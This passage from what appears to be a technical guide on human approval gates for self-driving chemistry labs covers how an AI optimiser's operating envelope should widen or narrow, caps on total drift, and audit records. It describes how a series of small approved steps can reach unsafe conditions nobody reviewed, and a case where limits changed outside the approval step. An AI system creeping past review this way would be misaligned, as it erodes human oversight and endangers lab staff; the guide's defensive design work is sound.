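Even a successful run should widen the envelope only slightly. Suppose a specialist approves 75 °C and 0.45 M, and the reaction goes well. If the lab adds this point to its six earlier runs and redraws the convex hull, the hull grows from 50% to 89% of the box between the range limits. A lab that relied on the hull alone would add nearly two-fifths of the box to its envelope on the evidence of one experiment. A safer rule would add a small zone around the new point, perhaps 3 °C and 0.02 M in each direction, and keep the heat limits in force.

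A chemist who has approved 50 similar proposals may want the software to approve the next one. Bindschaedler and colleagues would allow it to reuse an earlier decision only if the policy version is unchanged, the relevant details match exactly and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. A broader rule must state which cases it covers and which checks make them safe, and past agreement alone does not justify it. The group tested the design on 271,035 past records from code review, translation and writing assistance, so its value in a working lab is unproven.

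### Small steps and a cap on total movement

If every successful run extends the envelope, a series of small extensions can reach conditions that nobody would have approved in one step. Suppose the toluene reaction fills 1 ml of a 2 ml vial, and the optimiser proposes 5% more liquid. The chemist approves it because the change is small. The run succeeds, the limit rises, and the optimiser proposes another 5% increase.

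After ten such steps, the vial contains 1.63 ml of liquid and 0.37 ml of gas space. If the reaction makes gas, it now makes 63% more, in about a third of the original space. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the starting material turned into gas at 0.45 M and 120 °C, the pressure from that gas would rise from 1.5 to about 6.5 bar. A vial rated for 5 bar could burst, even though no single proposal changed the volume by more than 5%.

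A limit on the size of each step doesn't prevent this. The University of Illinois's advice never to scale up more than fivefold at a time would still permit a 625-fold increase in four steps. The lab also needs a cap on total movement, measured from the last value that received a full review:

|new limit − last fully reviewed limit| ≤ cap

With a cap of 0.15 ml, the chemist could approve the first two increases, to 1.05 and 1.10 ml. The third, to 1.16 ml, would go to the specialist, who would see the total change and the pressure it could cause. Only the specialist's full review would reset the starting point.

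The lab should also cap the predicted temperature and pressure, because small changes in several variables can add up. Raising a reaction's temperature from 75 to 80 °C and its concentration from 0.30 to 0.35 M adds 10 °C to its MTSR, even if each change is within its own cap.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a related safeguard in their design, requiring every reuse of an approval to point to an original decision, so that a reused approval cannot justify another reuse. A trigger that measures distance could likewise measure from fully reviewed runs and ignore runs that the lab accepted only because they were close to one.

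### What should narrow the envelope

The software can narrow the envelope without waiting for a reviewer, because the worst result is some unnecessary reviews. The table gives possible rules for the toluene platform.

| Event | What needs approval again | What restores automatic running |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or near miss | Similar reactions, and all work on the equipment involved | Someone finds the cause and tests the correction |
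| New equipment | All reactions on that equipment | The lab checks its ratings and repeats the most demanding validated runs |
| New model version | Proposals in sparsely tested parts of the envelope | The trigger passes the incident replay, and a sample of the new proposals shows no new kinds of hazard |
| New reagent batch | Reactions that use the batch | Purity checks and a mid-range run give the usual results |

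A new model version doesn't change the chemistry, so the old runs are still valid evidence. But a new optimiser may search parts of the envelope that the old one rarely visited. If the new model writes the hazard warnings in the packet, the lab should repeat the seeded tests, since reviewers may respond to its warnings differently.

### The record of each decision

A lab can apply these rules only if it knows what it approved and why. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, published in October 2026, lists the minimum contents of a record in six groups. The table applies these groups to an approved run at 75 °C and 0.30 M and adds two that an approval gate needs.

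| Group | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Identity | Numbers for the run and each event, with links to the events that led to it |
| Observation | Sensor readings with units, times and calibration, and a flag for missing or outdated values |
| Action | The exact recipe, and evidence that the robot received the version that passed the checks |
| Execution | The heater used, its replies and any fault |
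| Safety | The version of the limits, the result of each check, the decision and any override |
| Environment | Software versions, settings, random seed and differences between clocks |
| Review (added) | The packet as the chemist saw it, the chemist's name and authority, the reason and the decision time |
| Optimiser (added) | The predicted yield and its uncertainty, and the alternatives considered |

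The framework separately records the proposal, the gate's decision, the command to the equipment, the equipment's acknowledgement, completion, and any action to recover from a failure. An investigator can then tell a bad proposal from a good one that the heater did not carry out correctly.

The software must save the proposal and the gate's decision before it sends a command. *La Agente Óptima* allows an operation to continue even if the software fails to write its audit entry. That is reasonable for calculating the next suggestion, but a robot should not heat a vial if the lab has no record of who approved the experiment.

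A log that lists only approvals and refusals leaves out information needed to audit them. *Brain API* (2026) compared such a log with a full decision record for AI agents. The full record contained enough information to answer all six of the study's audit questions, while the log contained enough to answer only two. For example, the log did not show which alternatives the system had considered or give enough detail to reproduce the decision.

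*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests using audit questions as an acceptance test for the record-keeping software. One useful question is whether anyone changed the limits before a run, and by what route. In Toronto, for example, the injection limit changed outside the approval step. A lab should also store the records so that any alteration can be detected, because the October framework's existing database does not by itself protect them from someone with administrator access. Most of that framework is still a proposal, and its developers have not yet validated replay from start to finish.

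Another good test is to correct a number. If someone discovers that the heat of reaction is 150 kJ per mole, not 15, the software should be able to list every approval that relied on the wrong figure and every extension of the envelope that followed from those approvals.
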